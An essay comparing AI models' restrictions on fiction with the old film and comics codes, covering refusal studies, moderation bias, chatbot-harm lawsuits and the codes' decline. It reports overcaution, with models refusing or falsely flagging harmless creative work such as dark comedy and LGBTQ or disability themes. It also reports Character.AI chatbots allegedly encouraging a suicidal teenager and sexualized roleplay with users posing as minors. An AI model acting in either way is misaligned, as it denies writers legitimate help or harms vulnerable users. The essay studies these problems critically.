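A model's narrator who tells the reader what a character has learned closely resembles the voice for good that film censors accepted as a balance to wrongdoing. The scolding cobbler in *Baby Face* and the prologue to *Madame Du Barry* did the same job. Studios added these morals to get particular films past the censors, but models also add them to harmless stories that no censor would have objected to.

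The films and the models' stories both have settled endings, but they settle different things. Breen's office wanted the guilty punished, and writers often arranged this by coincidence, as with the lightning that kills Rhoda in *The Bad Seed*. In the models' stories, the protagonist usually resolves the plot by choice, often by coming to accept something. None of these studies counted how often wrongdoers in models' stories get punished, so they offer no evidence of a rule that crime must be punished. The question doesn't arise in the festival stories, because hardly anyone in them does anything very wrong.

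The weakened villains are closer to what the film code's drafters wanted, since they worried more about attractive evil than about brutality. A queen who charms her way into a tower would have troubled them more than one who stands outside it shouting insults. The models also have trouble with self-serving characters, which recalls what happened to scheming heroines like Lily in *Baby Face*. But Breen's office removed such qualities from scripts on purpose, while the models may just be bad at writing them.

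Other resemblances are looser. The muted wars in the Palestinian and Israeli stories resemble *Fury*, MGM's film about lynching that could not deal with race. But Breen's objections to *Fury* are on record, whereas GPT-4o-mini's prompt never mentioned war. The codes have no real equivalent to the repeated lighthouses and festivals, since they restricted what a story could show but did not make writers reuse the same names and settings.

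Screenwriters under the code learned to hint, whereas models tend to explain what a human author would leave to the reader. *StoryScope* found that the narrator commented on the theme in about three out of four model-written stories.

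## Who bears the cost when models restrict fiction

David Hajdu could list the people who never worked in comics again after the 1950s. A similar list for language models would be hard to compile, because a novelist usually loses some time or an idea when a model refuses a request, and seldom a job. Researchers have instead asked writers about their frustrations and measured which texts moderation tools wrongly flag. Both kinds of evidence suggest that restrictions burden some people more than others, but they point to different people.

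### The comedians' complaint

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind asked twenty professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and ten online, to write material with a language model. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports that each comedian spent about 45 minutes with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. One participant compared the jokes to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The models averaged 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent.

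Some of the comedians objected that the filters did their editing for them, and too early. They were used to writing weak or offensive jokes and then deciding for themselves which to cut or rework. One said that a model starts cutting "before you have a chance to explore". Joseph Breen's staff, by contrast, stepped in only after someone had written a script. Another comedian pointed out that a writer who dislikes a model's bad line can leave it out.

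The comedians also thought the filters treated some people's humour worse than others'. A woman who asked for a comic monologue about Asian women got a statement about "fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and received one. A third complained that the model was taking out "the gay language", and a fourth couldn't get it to work with "white supremacy" or "terrorist". A comedian who wrote dark material said the model stopped helping because it seemed to treat the jokes as a sign of suicide risk.

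These are anecdotes about models now three years old. The two monologue requests came from different people and may have been worded differently, and refusals vary by chance. The researchers expected complaints about censorship and raised the subject in the discussions. But they recruited only comedians who already used AI, who were probably more forgiving of it than most. The comedians also blamed the dull jokes on the models' lack of personal experience and ignorance of the audience, which looser filters would not have fixed.

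### Text about minorities

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested whether moderation tools treat identity groups differently. They ran more than half a million online comments and other short texts through five tools, along with about 24,000 longer texts, mostly synopses of films and television episodes. They then looked only at texts that human raters or age ratings had marked as acceptable, so that every flag was a mistake. For tools that give a yes-or-no answer, each group's score was

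suppression = share of acceptable texts about the group that the tool flags / share of all acceptable texts that it flags.

A score of 2 means that the tool wrongly flags texts about that group at twice the overall rate.

On the short texts, the minority group usually fared worse than its majority counterpart, except on race. Results were mixed on the longer texts, which are closer to fiction. Texts about white and non-white people fared about equally. Texts about non-Christian religions fared worst with Google's tool and Meta's Llama Guard, while texts about men fared worst with OpenAI's tool, with a score of 5.05. Anthropic's tool wrongly flagged about a quarter of the texts about men, compared with 8 per cent overall.

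The result for men is hard to interpret. Nearly half of the longer texts about men came from a set of moderation examples published by OpenAI rather than from films or television. Violence was also the most common subject among the wrongly flagged longer texts, so texts about men may have been wrongly flagged more often because their plots were more violent. Still, the comedians' impression that filters spare white men does not hold for every tool.

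The tools also tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hatred, and texts about gay or straight people for sexual content. A novelist with a disabled heroine might therefore have a book flagged for self-harm even if the plot contains none.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent pattern in tests of three newer tools on sentences from the web. The table shows what share of the sentences mentioning each group the tools flagged.

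| Tool | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are high because the researchers used only sentences that at least one older filter had already caught. One of those filters, a list of sexual words, caught 77 per cent of the sentences about transgender people and 49 per cent of those about cisgender people, so the newer tools may have reacted partly to sexual vocabulary and not to identity. Llama Guard flagged 96 per cent of the sentences about Central Americans, the study's most striking figure, but the list of sexual words caught 99 per cent of them, which suggests that many came from sexual web pages.

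Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91 per cent of those that the newer tools flagged. That is not a general error rate, because the researchers had chosen extra sentences on which the tools disagreed. One sentence the students would have kept praised a lesbian character and a drag queen as the most compelling in a story. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderators, two of three models flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing, a line that could appear in many novels.

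Slurs reclaimed by the groups they target are a harder case, and novelists need them for realistic dialogue. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs against Black people, women or LGBTQ people. People from those communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or hostile. The systems' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They did worst on the n-word, where only one system scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

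However, the people who judged the posts barely agreed with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected these judgements, reports agreement within each community of only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and 0.21 for the slur against women, on a similar scale. The systems did worst where people disagreed most, so their low scores probably come partly from inconsistent human judgements. Novels also usually reveal who is speaking, which posts seldom do, and a model that used that context could do better with fiction than these scores suggest.

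### Survivors and genre writers

The clearest evidence that restrictions harm people describing violence they have lived through comes from medical research. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had two small Llama models list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The researchers concluded that the models' safety limits led to "substantial narrative erasure", meaning parts of the men's accounts were missing from the analysis. Larger commercial models might lose far less, and analysing an interview differs from writing a story. But someone who wants help with a memoir of abuse has to give a model the same sort of material, because the violence is the subject of the memoir.

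Among genre writers, romance novelists who write sex scenes probably get the most refusals. In the chat logs that Deshmukh and colleagues studied, OpenAI's older models refused requests for explicit stories about twelve times as often as requests for other stories. Some of those explicit requests were for fetish material that no romance publisher would want, so the rate for romance may be lower.

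Crime, horror and war writers are more exposed to the classifiers around a model. When Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of the longer texts that each tool had wrongly flagged, they found violence in 29 of OpenAI's and 32 of Anthropic's. Many were synopses with shootings, action sequences or paranormal events. Google's tool also has a separate category for war and conflict, so a cautious app developer could use it to block war stories altogether. These figures don't measure how much the mistaken flags harm writers, because the tests can't distinguish a writer who loses a minute and gets the scene on a second attempt from one who gives up on a subject.

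Online complaints show what the losses feel like but not how common they are, since people seldom post about a request that went smoothly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, compared the policies of 14 AI tools with discussions on Reddit. They found that moderation often blocked malicious material, but its failures and the lack of help afterwards often frustrated users. The policies seldom explained how to appeal.

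Some complaints are weak evidence that a restriction even exists. On OpenAI's community forum, one user protested that ChatGPT had ruled out explicit content for good, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised erotica for adults. A model's statements about its maker's plans are unreliable, so the post is mainly evidence that the user could not find out the policy.

### Games and writing tools built on another company's model

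The game AI Dungeon lets players type any action they like and has a language model continue the story. The *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) reports that OpenAI imposed content limits on AI Dungeon before any other application built on its GPT-3 model. OpenAI acted because some players had generated sexual scenarios involving minors. The episode showed that a small developer's product depends on its supplier's rules, much as an independent film producer depended on the big studios' cinemas.

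Even rare mistakes matter more in a game than in a novelist's drafts, because the game sends the model a new request on every turn. If each request has a chance *e* of a refusal, and the refusals are independent, then

chance of at least one refusal in *n* turns = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

At the 1.9 per cent refusal rate for non-explicit stories in the chat logs, a player would have a 62 per cent chance of meeting a refusal within 50 turns. At 0.2 per cent, the chance would be about 10 per cent. In practice, refusals cluster around certain subjects, so most players of a gentle game would see fewer and players of a grim one would see more.

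A developer also has to adapt when the supplier changes its filters. In the *EnigmaForge* tests, the filters blocked many more puzzles with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, so a studio that had built a puzzle game on Fable 5 could hardly have moved to Fable 5.1. It could have switched to GPT-6 Astra, or to an open-weight model whose filters nobody else controls, but it would have had to test its game again.

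Developers do have one advantage over ordinary users. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chat websites consistently moderate more strictly than the direct connections programmers use. A novelist who uses the website may therefore get more refusals than a small company that sends the same request to the same model directly.

### Writers can do without a model

The strongest objection to treating content policies as a new version of the old codes is that a refusal isn't censorship, and on that narrow question it is mostly right. Novelists wrote without language models until a few years ago, and they still can. A refusal doesn't delete anything they have written or stop a publisher from accepting it. An AI company that won't write a torture scene is much like a ghostwriter who turns down a commission, and few people would call the ghostwriter a censor.

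*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses Fisher's view that what people generate through a language model is not their own speech. If Fisher is right, a model can't silence a writer by refusing to generate a scene. The paper itself, however, argues that a platform frustrates a user's interest in free speech when it removes an AI-made political video the user has posted. That argument supports a writer's claim to publish a generated scene, but it doesn't oblige a company to generate one.

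The best reply is that if many writers draft with the same few models, the models' habits can change what people write without anyone forbidding anything. Switching models works well against a refusal but poorly against softening, because the five models in *StoryScope* wrote much more like one another than like human authors. A novelist who doesn't notice that a scene has been softened also has no reason to rewrite it. The effect could build up over several drafts. Li and colleagues describe "anchoring", in which a model relies too heavily on earlier text, so a mild first draft could make later ones mild too.

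How much this matters depends on how many writers use models, how much of the finished text the models write, and how much of the softening survives revision. The studies described here provide little evidence on any of these. The chat logs don't show how many of the story requests came from people who publish fiction. The researchers who studied comedians recruited only those who already used AI. In a 2026 study, 18 of 22 creative writers had used a model for creative writing, but the participants had volunteered for research on AI, so the share among writers in general could be much lower.

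The comedians' working habits suggest that experienced writers may be fairly well protected. Several used the models for a rough draft or the structure of a sketch and wrote the funny parts themselves. Someone who rewrites that heavily will probably restore an insult the model left out. People who accept the first version they get are probably less protected, and they may include many beginners.

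### Refusals that help a writer

That 2026 study, *Beyond Compliance*, tested whether a refusal could make writers think about how much they rely on AI. Each of the 22 writers brought three requests from their own unfinished work, one each for planning, drafting and revising. A chatbot built on GPT-4o refused all of these harmless requests. It explained what an AI could not do, argued that the writer would miss something by asking it, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting. The writers compared versions of the refusal in different tones, from romantic to openly insulting, and one version that first asked why they wanted help.

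Some refusals changed the writers' plans. One writer had been ready only to edit the AI's output, but decided to look for other people's experiences first to make the story more realistic. Another had wanted new ideas from the model and decided to go back to existing notes instead. A writer working on a story about a real religion took the refusal as a warning that the AI's feedback might be misleading.

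Other writers found the same treatment useless or discouraging. One said that a refusal early on, when ideas are still unclear, might make a person give up. Another saw no point in refusing help with a passage the writer already had clearly in mind. Some liked the insulting tone because it felt like a challenge, while others found it too personal.

The researchers had told the writers to expect refusals and asked them to reflect on each one. Without those instructions, people working alone might just have opened a different chatbot. The study also did not track whether the writers' stories improved. Its refusals were very different from the ones the comedians met, because they included suggestions for continuing the work and did not imply that the subject was improper. The writers wanted refusals at different stages, and some did not want them at all, so such refusals would probably work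 best as a setting that writers could turn on themselves. One of the comedians had asked for much the same control over the safety filters.

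## What harm the restrictions were meant to prevent

Restrictions on fiction slow writers down and sometimes keep a story from being told, so they are worth having only if they prevent some harm. The reformers who demanded the film and comics codes worried most about children and thought stories could lead them into crime. Researchers tested that belief for films around 1930, with mixed results. A psychiatrist claimed to have proved it for comics, but he altered his evidence. AI companies have some of the same worries, along with a few that don't depend on whether stories corrupt people.

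### The Payne Fund studies

In 1928 William Short, who ran a reform group called the Motion Picture Research Council, asked a group of university psychologists, sociologists and educators how to find out what films did to children. According to the preface to *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, one of the resulting books, there were plenty of opinions on the subject but "few substantial facts". The Payne Fund, a private foundation interested in young people's welfare, paid for thirteen research projects, including Edgar Dale's survey of 1,500 films. W. W. Charters of Ohio State University directed the research, and the books began to appear in 1933.

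Some of the projects could prove much more than others. The sociologist Herbert Blumer had more than 1,500 students write "autobiographies" of their filmgoing, according to Children and Youth in History's *Kissing Rudy Valentino*. The autobiographies are good evidence of what young people remembered feeling and copying, but a student who blamed a film for a later misdeed could easily have been wrong about the cause. The Bioscope's *Movies and conduct* (2008) objects that such studies reveal more about the researchers' prejudices than about the young people. That is a little unfair to Blumer, who concluded that children imitated film characters only briefly and came to no lasting harm.

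Frank Shuttleworth and Mark May compared children who went to the cinema often with children who seldom went. The frequent filmgoers did worse at school, cooperated less and deceived more, and their teachers thought less of them. Films may have caused some of this, but unsupervised children probably went to the cinema more, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Ruth Peterson and Louis Thurstone used a better method in *The Effect of Motion Pictures on the Social Attitudes of High School Children* (1932). They measured schoolchildren's attitudes with a questionnaire before and after showing them a film. Pupils in an Illinois town who watched *The Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's 1915 epic glorifying the Ku Klux Klan, became more hostile to Black people, and much of the change remained five months later. Another film made children friendlier towards Chinese people.

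The questionnaire answers were solid evidence that a film can change what children think, though not that it can lead them to commit crimes. They also pointed to a weakness in the film code, which had few rules about racial hatred beyond a clause on treating other nations fairly and a later list of slurs. Joseph Breen's office even kept racial prejudice out of *Fury*, a film against lynching.

Paul Cressey's study of boys in East Harlem might have come closest to testing the link with crime, but he never completed it for the Fund. He argued in 1938 that a film's effect depended on the viewer's family, neighbourhood, personality and situation. Charters had proposed a much simpler formula:

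total influence = general influence × content × attendance.

Under this formula, a child who goes to the cinema twice as often receives twice the influence, and halving the harmful content halves the harm. But nobody had measured all three quantities on scales that could sensibly be multiplied. If Cressey was right, "general influence" also varies so much from one child to another that a single figure for it would mean little.

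The public mostly heard the alarming findings, which Henry James Forman emphasised in his popular summary, *Our Movie Made Children*. According to Macmillan's *Social Psychology Studies*, some politicians later used the research to attack the film industry.

### Wertham's cases

Fredric Wertham told the senators in 1954 that he had no reasonable doubt comics were an important contributing factor in many cases of delinquency (the National Archives reproduces his testimony). He thought normal children were in the most danger. His evidence came from children he and his colleagues had treated in New York, whom he quotes throughout *Seduction of the Innocent*. The book has no citations or bibliography. He said he had studied thousands of children and compared delinquents with others, but he never published the figures or described the comparison groups.

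Frederic Thrasher, a sociologist who had worked with Cressey on the East Harlem research, argued in 1949 that Wertham relied on selected extreme cases, and that neither he nor anyone else had produced acceptable evidence for or against a link between comics and delinquency. The Senate Judiciary Committee repeated the criticism in its 1955 report and noted that the statistics were still missing.

The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers to most researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, was searching them for letters from librarians when she noticed that the case notes did not match his book. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), she showed that Wertham had changed children's words, left out facts that hurt his argument and rearranged passages from different sessions.

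*BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, a University of Illinois News Bureau article about Tilley's research, describes several of the cases. Carlisle, a fifteen-year-old in a gang, told Wertham that one comic was instructive about burglaries and hold-ups. In Wertham's book, Carlisle's remarks seem to come from five boys aged thirteen to fifteen. Wertham also left out Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from films: "Movies help a lot." He blamed the truancy of thirteen-year-old Dorothy on crime comics and her admiration for the jungle heroine Sheena, without mentioning that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home. Dorothy was a colleague's patient, and Wertham had never met her.

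Wertham quoted another boy to suggest that *Batman* had influenced the boy's sexual behaviour. Wertham's notes show that the boy preferred *Superman* and crime and war comics, and that he had earlier been assaulted. Tilley found some of Wertham's evidence unaltered, but the changes were too frequent to be accidental.

Accurate case notes would not have proved his claim either, because most teenagers read comics, and a psychiatrist who asked troubled teenagers about them was bound to find readers. Tilley cites market surveys showing that more than 80 per cent of teenagers read comics. Even if every delinquent teenager did, delinquents would have been at most 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) as likely to read them as teenagers in general.

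A proper test of whether comics contributed to delinquency would have compared how much, and what, delinquents and otherwise similar children read. Wertham's definition of a crime comic was too broad to help, since it covered almost everything. Tilley explained in an essay for Boing Boing (2013) that Wertham counted stories in which cartoon animals hit each other on the head. She also pointed out that he opposed outright censorship and wanted the government to limit sales to younger readers. The Comics Code instead applied a standard meant for children to comics that adults read too.

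### Whether the codes reduced delinquency

Wertham's failure does not show that comics were harmless. Harris Peck, who directed mental health services for a New York City court, told the senators that comics were unlikely to be a main cause of delinquency but might encourage a child already inclined towards it. This claim is more modest and does not depend on Wertham's cases. It is still hard to base a code on it, because a publisher can't know which readers already have that inclination.

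State governments restricted comics without settling whether they caused delinquency. Moore describes a 1950 New York legislative report that found too little evidence of a link. The state began passing laws on comics four years later. In 1956, Pennsylvania's governor signed a ban on selling obscene comics to minors, despite a statement that the connection with delinquency was "not capable of statistical demonstration".

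Nobody seems to have measured the effect of either code on children's behaviour. The crude figures don't suggest a large benefit. *Newsweek* reported in 1955 that crime had risen by 33.4 per cent since 1940, largely because of teenagers, according to DocsTeach's *Batman, No. 90*. The film code was in force for that whole period. Juvenile court cases also kept rising in the late 1950s, after the horror comics had gone. These figures can't show that the codes failed, because population growth and changes in policing also affect them, and delinquency might have risen faster without the codes.

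Officials tended to judge the codes by what was in the films and comics. A contributor to the *International Review of Educational Cinematography* (1934) complained that three years of self-regulation had done little to reduce criticism of films' moral tone. When Estes Kefauver said in 1956 that the comics situation had improved, he was referring to the comics' content and had no evidence that children were behaving better.

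A few of the dangers in comics were more concrete. The senators described an advertisement called "Sportsman's Paradise", which offered a crossbow, a throwing dagger and a .22-calibre automatic by post. The coupon asked buyers to state their age, but the seller required no proof. The code's ban on advertising knives had a better basis than its ban on vampires, because a child could get a weapon through an advertisement whether or not the stories affected his morals. The senators also heard about children in institutions who had hurt themselves jumping from high places to fly like comic-book heroes. The code did nothing about that, and comics continued to show Superman flying.

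### How a model differs from a film or a comic

In 1934 everyone in a cinema saw the same film, and a worried parent could go and see it, just as a parent in 1954 could pick up a child's comic. A language model writes for one person and responds to what that person has just told it, which may be something they have told nobody else. It can also write new instructions that work and that no reviewer has read.

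A model can do harm in ways that a person can in conversation, for example by encouraging someone who is suicidal or telling someone who wants to poison another person how to do it. Explaining these harms doesn't require a theory about how stories shape morals. Four concerns bear on fiction in particular: sexual content involving minors, young users' attachment to invented characters, real people in sexual or violent scenes, and stories containing dangerous instructions that readers could follow.

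### Sexual content involving minors

A chatbot that plays out a sexual scene with a child harms the child directly, as an adult doing the same would. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes an allegation from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects reports of AI incidents, that Character.AI's chatbots engaged in "grooming, sexualized roleplay, and predatory behavior" towards users posing as minors. Because the users were only posing, this is evidence of how the chatbots would behave with children, but not of how many children encountered such behavior.

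When an adult asks for a story about an invented child, no child takes part in the conversation. American courts have treated the difference between real and invented children as important. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images that only appeared to show minors. The government had argued that such images might encourage abusers or help them groom children, but the Court thought the connection too indirect. Congress passed a narrower law the next year.

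That ruling limits Congress, not AI companies, which have good reasons to refuse to produce sexual descriptions of children. They can't verify from a conversation whether the user will show the text to a real child, or whether a user who claims to be an adult is one. Some AI Dungeon players also asked for this material early on. The ban restricts serious writers little, because a novel about abuse and its consequences does not need a sexual description of a child.

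### Character.AI and young users

Character.AI's users talk to invented characters, most of which other users created. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, earlier that year.

Garcia alleged that her son withdrew from his family because of a relationship he formed with a Character.AI chatbot, and that the company had no proper safeguards against this. She also alleged that the service did not respond adequately when he mentioned harming himself. According to court documents described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, he was messaging the chatbot just before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

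Other families sued, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four more in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filing, quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026), described a "mediated settlement in principle" that still needed a court's approval. The parties did not disclose the terms at the time. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

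It is hard to tell whether chatbots harm teenagers, since lonely or depressed teenagers may be the ones who talk to them most. Shuttleworth and May could not answer a similar question about cause. The evidence is better than Wertham's in one respect, because chat logs record exactly what a chatbot told a particular teenager and when. Wertham had only children's recollections of comics, which he then rewrote.

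Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in an announcement quoted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The lawsuits can't have been its only problem, because it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and its founders had left for Google in 2024.

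A buyer won the Character.ai app at auction for $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing on the sale is due to begin on 7 December. The sale covers about 21 million American accounts, including more than 2 million that belong to minors. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to an unrestricted transfer of users' chats. Film studios and comics publishers never held comparable records of what children had confided.

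OpenAI faces similar claims about ChatGPT. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. Courts have not yet decided these cases.

Most of this litigation is about companionship and how a chatbot responds to a user in danger, and limits on plots would do little about either. A teenager can become attached to a gentle, affectionate character who never mentions sex or violence. Character.AI responded in late 2025 by barring users under eighteen from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. That rule restricts who may use a particular kind of fiction, and it would make no sense for a short story.

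### Real people in invented scenes

A false sexual scene can humiliate the person it depicts even if it has no effect on anyone's morals. Film studios learned this in 1934, the year the seal came in. MGM's *Rasputin and the Empress* implied that Rasputin had raped or seduced a princess, and Princess Irina Yusupov persuaded an English jury that audiences would take the character for her. She won £25,000 under ordinary libel law, which protected her where the film code had not.

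Models make such scenes much easier to produce. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's Grok alter photographs of real women and some children so that they appeared undressed or nearly undressed. In May 2025, the United States had made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. That law does not cover prose, and the best evidence of harm is also about pictures.

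Text can still hurt people. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found that someone had made a Character.AI chatbot using the name and photograph of his daughter, who had been murdered in 2006. The company removed the chatbot after the family complained.

The harm from fiction about real people usually depends on someone other than the writer seeing it. A private draft that puts a politician in a fistfight harms nobody, and satire and historical fiction could hardly exist without real people. A strict rule against sexual scenes about identifiable living people is therefore easier to defend than a general reluctance to write about such people.

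### Dangerous instructions

Some people use fiction to ask models for dangerous information. The senators of 1955 had a related worry, because several experts thought comics taught readers how to commit crimes. Wertham testified that he had comics explaining in detail how to steal from a locker at Grand Central station. The subcommittee's staff found that most crimes in comics took little finesse or imagination. One of the more sophisticated tips was that pickpockets do well in cafeterias, because a man hesitates to drop his tray to check his pockets.

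A model can adapt a method to what the user has available and correct the user's mistakes, whereas a comic gave every reader the same tip and could not answer questions about it.

How much a refusal helps depends on how hard the information is to find elsewhere and how much damage it could do. There seems to be no public count of people who got working instructions from a model's story and then used them. One successful biological weapon could be catastrophic, so a company can reasonably act without waiting for such a count. The case for refusing is much weaker for lock-picking, which a library book can teach. Even in the serious cases, it justifies leaving out the working details, but not removing the crime, the criminal's success or the reader's sympathy for the criminal.

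### Limits that still rest on moral influence

When an adult asks for a bloody or erotic scene about invented adults, the scene usually doesn't name a real person or teach a usable method. A company that restricts such scenes may fear bad publicity, or it may think they coarsen readers, which neither the Payne researchers nor Wertham established. OpenAI's rules make an exception for artistic settings, but a writer whose story falls outside it is in much the same position as a screenwriter whose script offended Breen.

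The case for softening villains and stating morals is even weaker. No company seems to have argued that ending a story with a swindler's repentance protects anyone, and the studies of models' fiction do not establish whether safety tuning causes such endings.

Dark stories are harder to judge when the user may be in distress. A model that ignored every sign of suicidal intent because it appeared in dialogue could miss a real emergency, which is the sort of failure Garcia alleged. But treating every bleak joke as a sign of danger will fail writers like the comedian who lost a model's help in 2023. Asking the user about possible distress, or offering support and then continuing the story, would handle the risk better than dropping the subject.

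A speech for a terrorist recruiter is partly a matter of direct harm, because someone could copy it out of the story and post it as propaganda. Unlike instructions for a poison, which work for anyone who follows them, the speech does harm only if it persuades people. Peterson and Thurstone found that one film made schoolchildren measurably more prejudiced, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But because they tested a feature-length epic on children, their result supports caution about writing propaganda on request more than keeping a convincing bigot out of an adult's novel.

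## How the codes loosened, and whether lab policies are following

Both codes ended without anyone having established whether films or comics led children into crime. Film studios dropped theirs in 1968, after the courts had weakened government censorship and forced the studios to give up their cinemas. Comics publishers kept theirs until 2011, long after they had found ways to sell comics without it.

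### How the film code lost its hold

The decline began with the Supreme Court's antitrust ruling of May 1948. The Department of Justice's *The Paramount Decrees* explains that the government had accused eight companies of conspiring to control the film business through their ownership of distribution and cinemas. The five that owned cinemas had to separate from them, although MGM's parent company took until the late 1950s to do so. Studios could no longer monopolise what a town's cinemas showed, according to EBSCO's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, et al*. A cinema chain independent of the studios could show a film without a seal if it expected the film to sell tickets.

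The next blow came from a short Italian film, Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle*, in which a peasant woman becomes pregnant by a stranger she takes for St Joseph. New York licensed the film in November 1950, and it ran for about eight weeks. The state's Board of Regents received hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it, judged it "sacrilegious" and had the licence withdrawn.

The distributor sued, and in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952) the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films. Justice Joseph McKenna had written in 1915 that films were only a business. Justice Tom Clark replied that publishers also sell books and newspapers for profit. Even if films could be especially harmful to the young, he wrote, that would not justify "substantially unbridled censorship". The Court left open whether a state could censor obscene films under a clearly drawn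 law, so some state boards kept operating for years.

The ruling did not directly affect Joseph Breen's office, because the First Amendment limits governments, not trade associations. But the studios had accepted their code partly as protection against government censors, and they needed that protection less once the censors started losing in court.

Television gave the studios a reason to want more freedom. Respress's 1973 master's thesis, *The New Motion Picture Rating Code and Its Effects on Teenage Audiences*, reports that the number of television sets quadrupled in the 1950s while cinema admissions fell by half. Families could watch wholesome stories at home, so cinemas needed something else to offer. Foreign films showed that franker stories had an audience. In 1950 Breen refused a seal to Vittorio De Sica's *Bicycle Thieves* over two brief scenes. Its distributor, Joseph Burstyn, would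 not cut them, and some large cinema chains showed the film anyway.

### *The Moon Is Blue* and the fifteen years after it

In June 1953 United Artists released Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue*, the first film distributed by a member of the studios' association after the film had been refused a seal. It is a comedy about a young woman who discusses her virginity with two men and remains a virgin. Breen's office had rejected the script because it treated seduction too lightly. Preminger filmed it anyway, and United Artists removed the clause in his contract that required a seal.

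The Legion of Decency condemned the film, and Kansas, Maryland and Ohio banned it. Three national cinema chains were still willing to show it. It cost about $400,000 and brought in about $3.5 million in rentals, the distributor's share of ticket sales. Courts had overturned the Maryland and Kansas bans by 1955.

The office objected to the film's attitude, and the code's drafters had also worried most about attitude in 1930. According to legend, the office objected to the word "virgin", but it did not single out that word in its letters.

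The code lasted another fifteen years, or twenty-two if one counts from 1946, when Howard Hughes's Western *The Outlaw* played without a seal. That was a less direct challenge, because Breen's office had approved the film and the association withdrew the seal over its advertising.

The studios often changed a rule after someone had profitably broken it. Preminger's *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, came out without a seal in December 1955. A year later the studios relaxed their ban on stories about drugs, and in 1961 the film received a seal, as did Preminger's earlier *The Moon Is Blue*.

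Some studios avoided the code by releasing films through subsidiaries. Columbia had promised not to distribute films without a seal, but the promise did not cover its subsidiaries. Columbia bought a small art-house distributor and used it to release *And God Created Woman*, a French film starring Brigitte Bardot. United Artists bought a similar company in 1958.

By the mid-1960s, exceptions to the film code were hard to limit. The association's board approved *The Pawnbroker*, a drama about a Holocaust survivor that included bare breasts, as a "special and unique case". In 1966 Warner Bros. kept most of the rough language in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* by agreeing that young people could see it only with an adult. Later that year, MGM released *Blowup* without a seal, using a company name it had invented to do so.

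The Supreme Court then gave cities and states a new way to regulate films. In April 1968, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, it allowed states to ban the sale to minors of sexual material that adults could legally buy. On the same day it struck down a Dallas ordinance that classified films by age, but only because the wording was too vague, so other cities could write clearer ones. Jack Valenti, head of the studios' association since 1966, introduced national age ratings on 1 November 1968. The studios had adopted their code to keep governments from regulating films, and they dropped it for much the same reason.

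### How comics outgrew their code

Comics publishers could avoid their code by printing a magazine, as William Gaines had done with *Mad*. In 1964 James Warren launched *Creepy*, a black-and-white horror magazine full of the vampires and ghouls that the code banned. Robert Crumb's *Zap Comix*, an underground comic full of sex and drugs, followed in 1968. It sold through shops that had never required the code's seal, but a New York court convicted booksellers of obscenity for selling the fourth issue.

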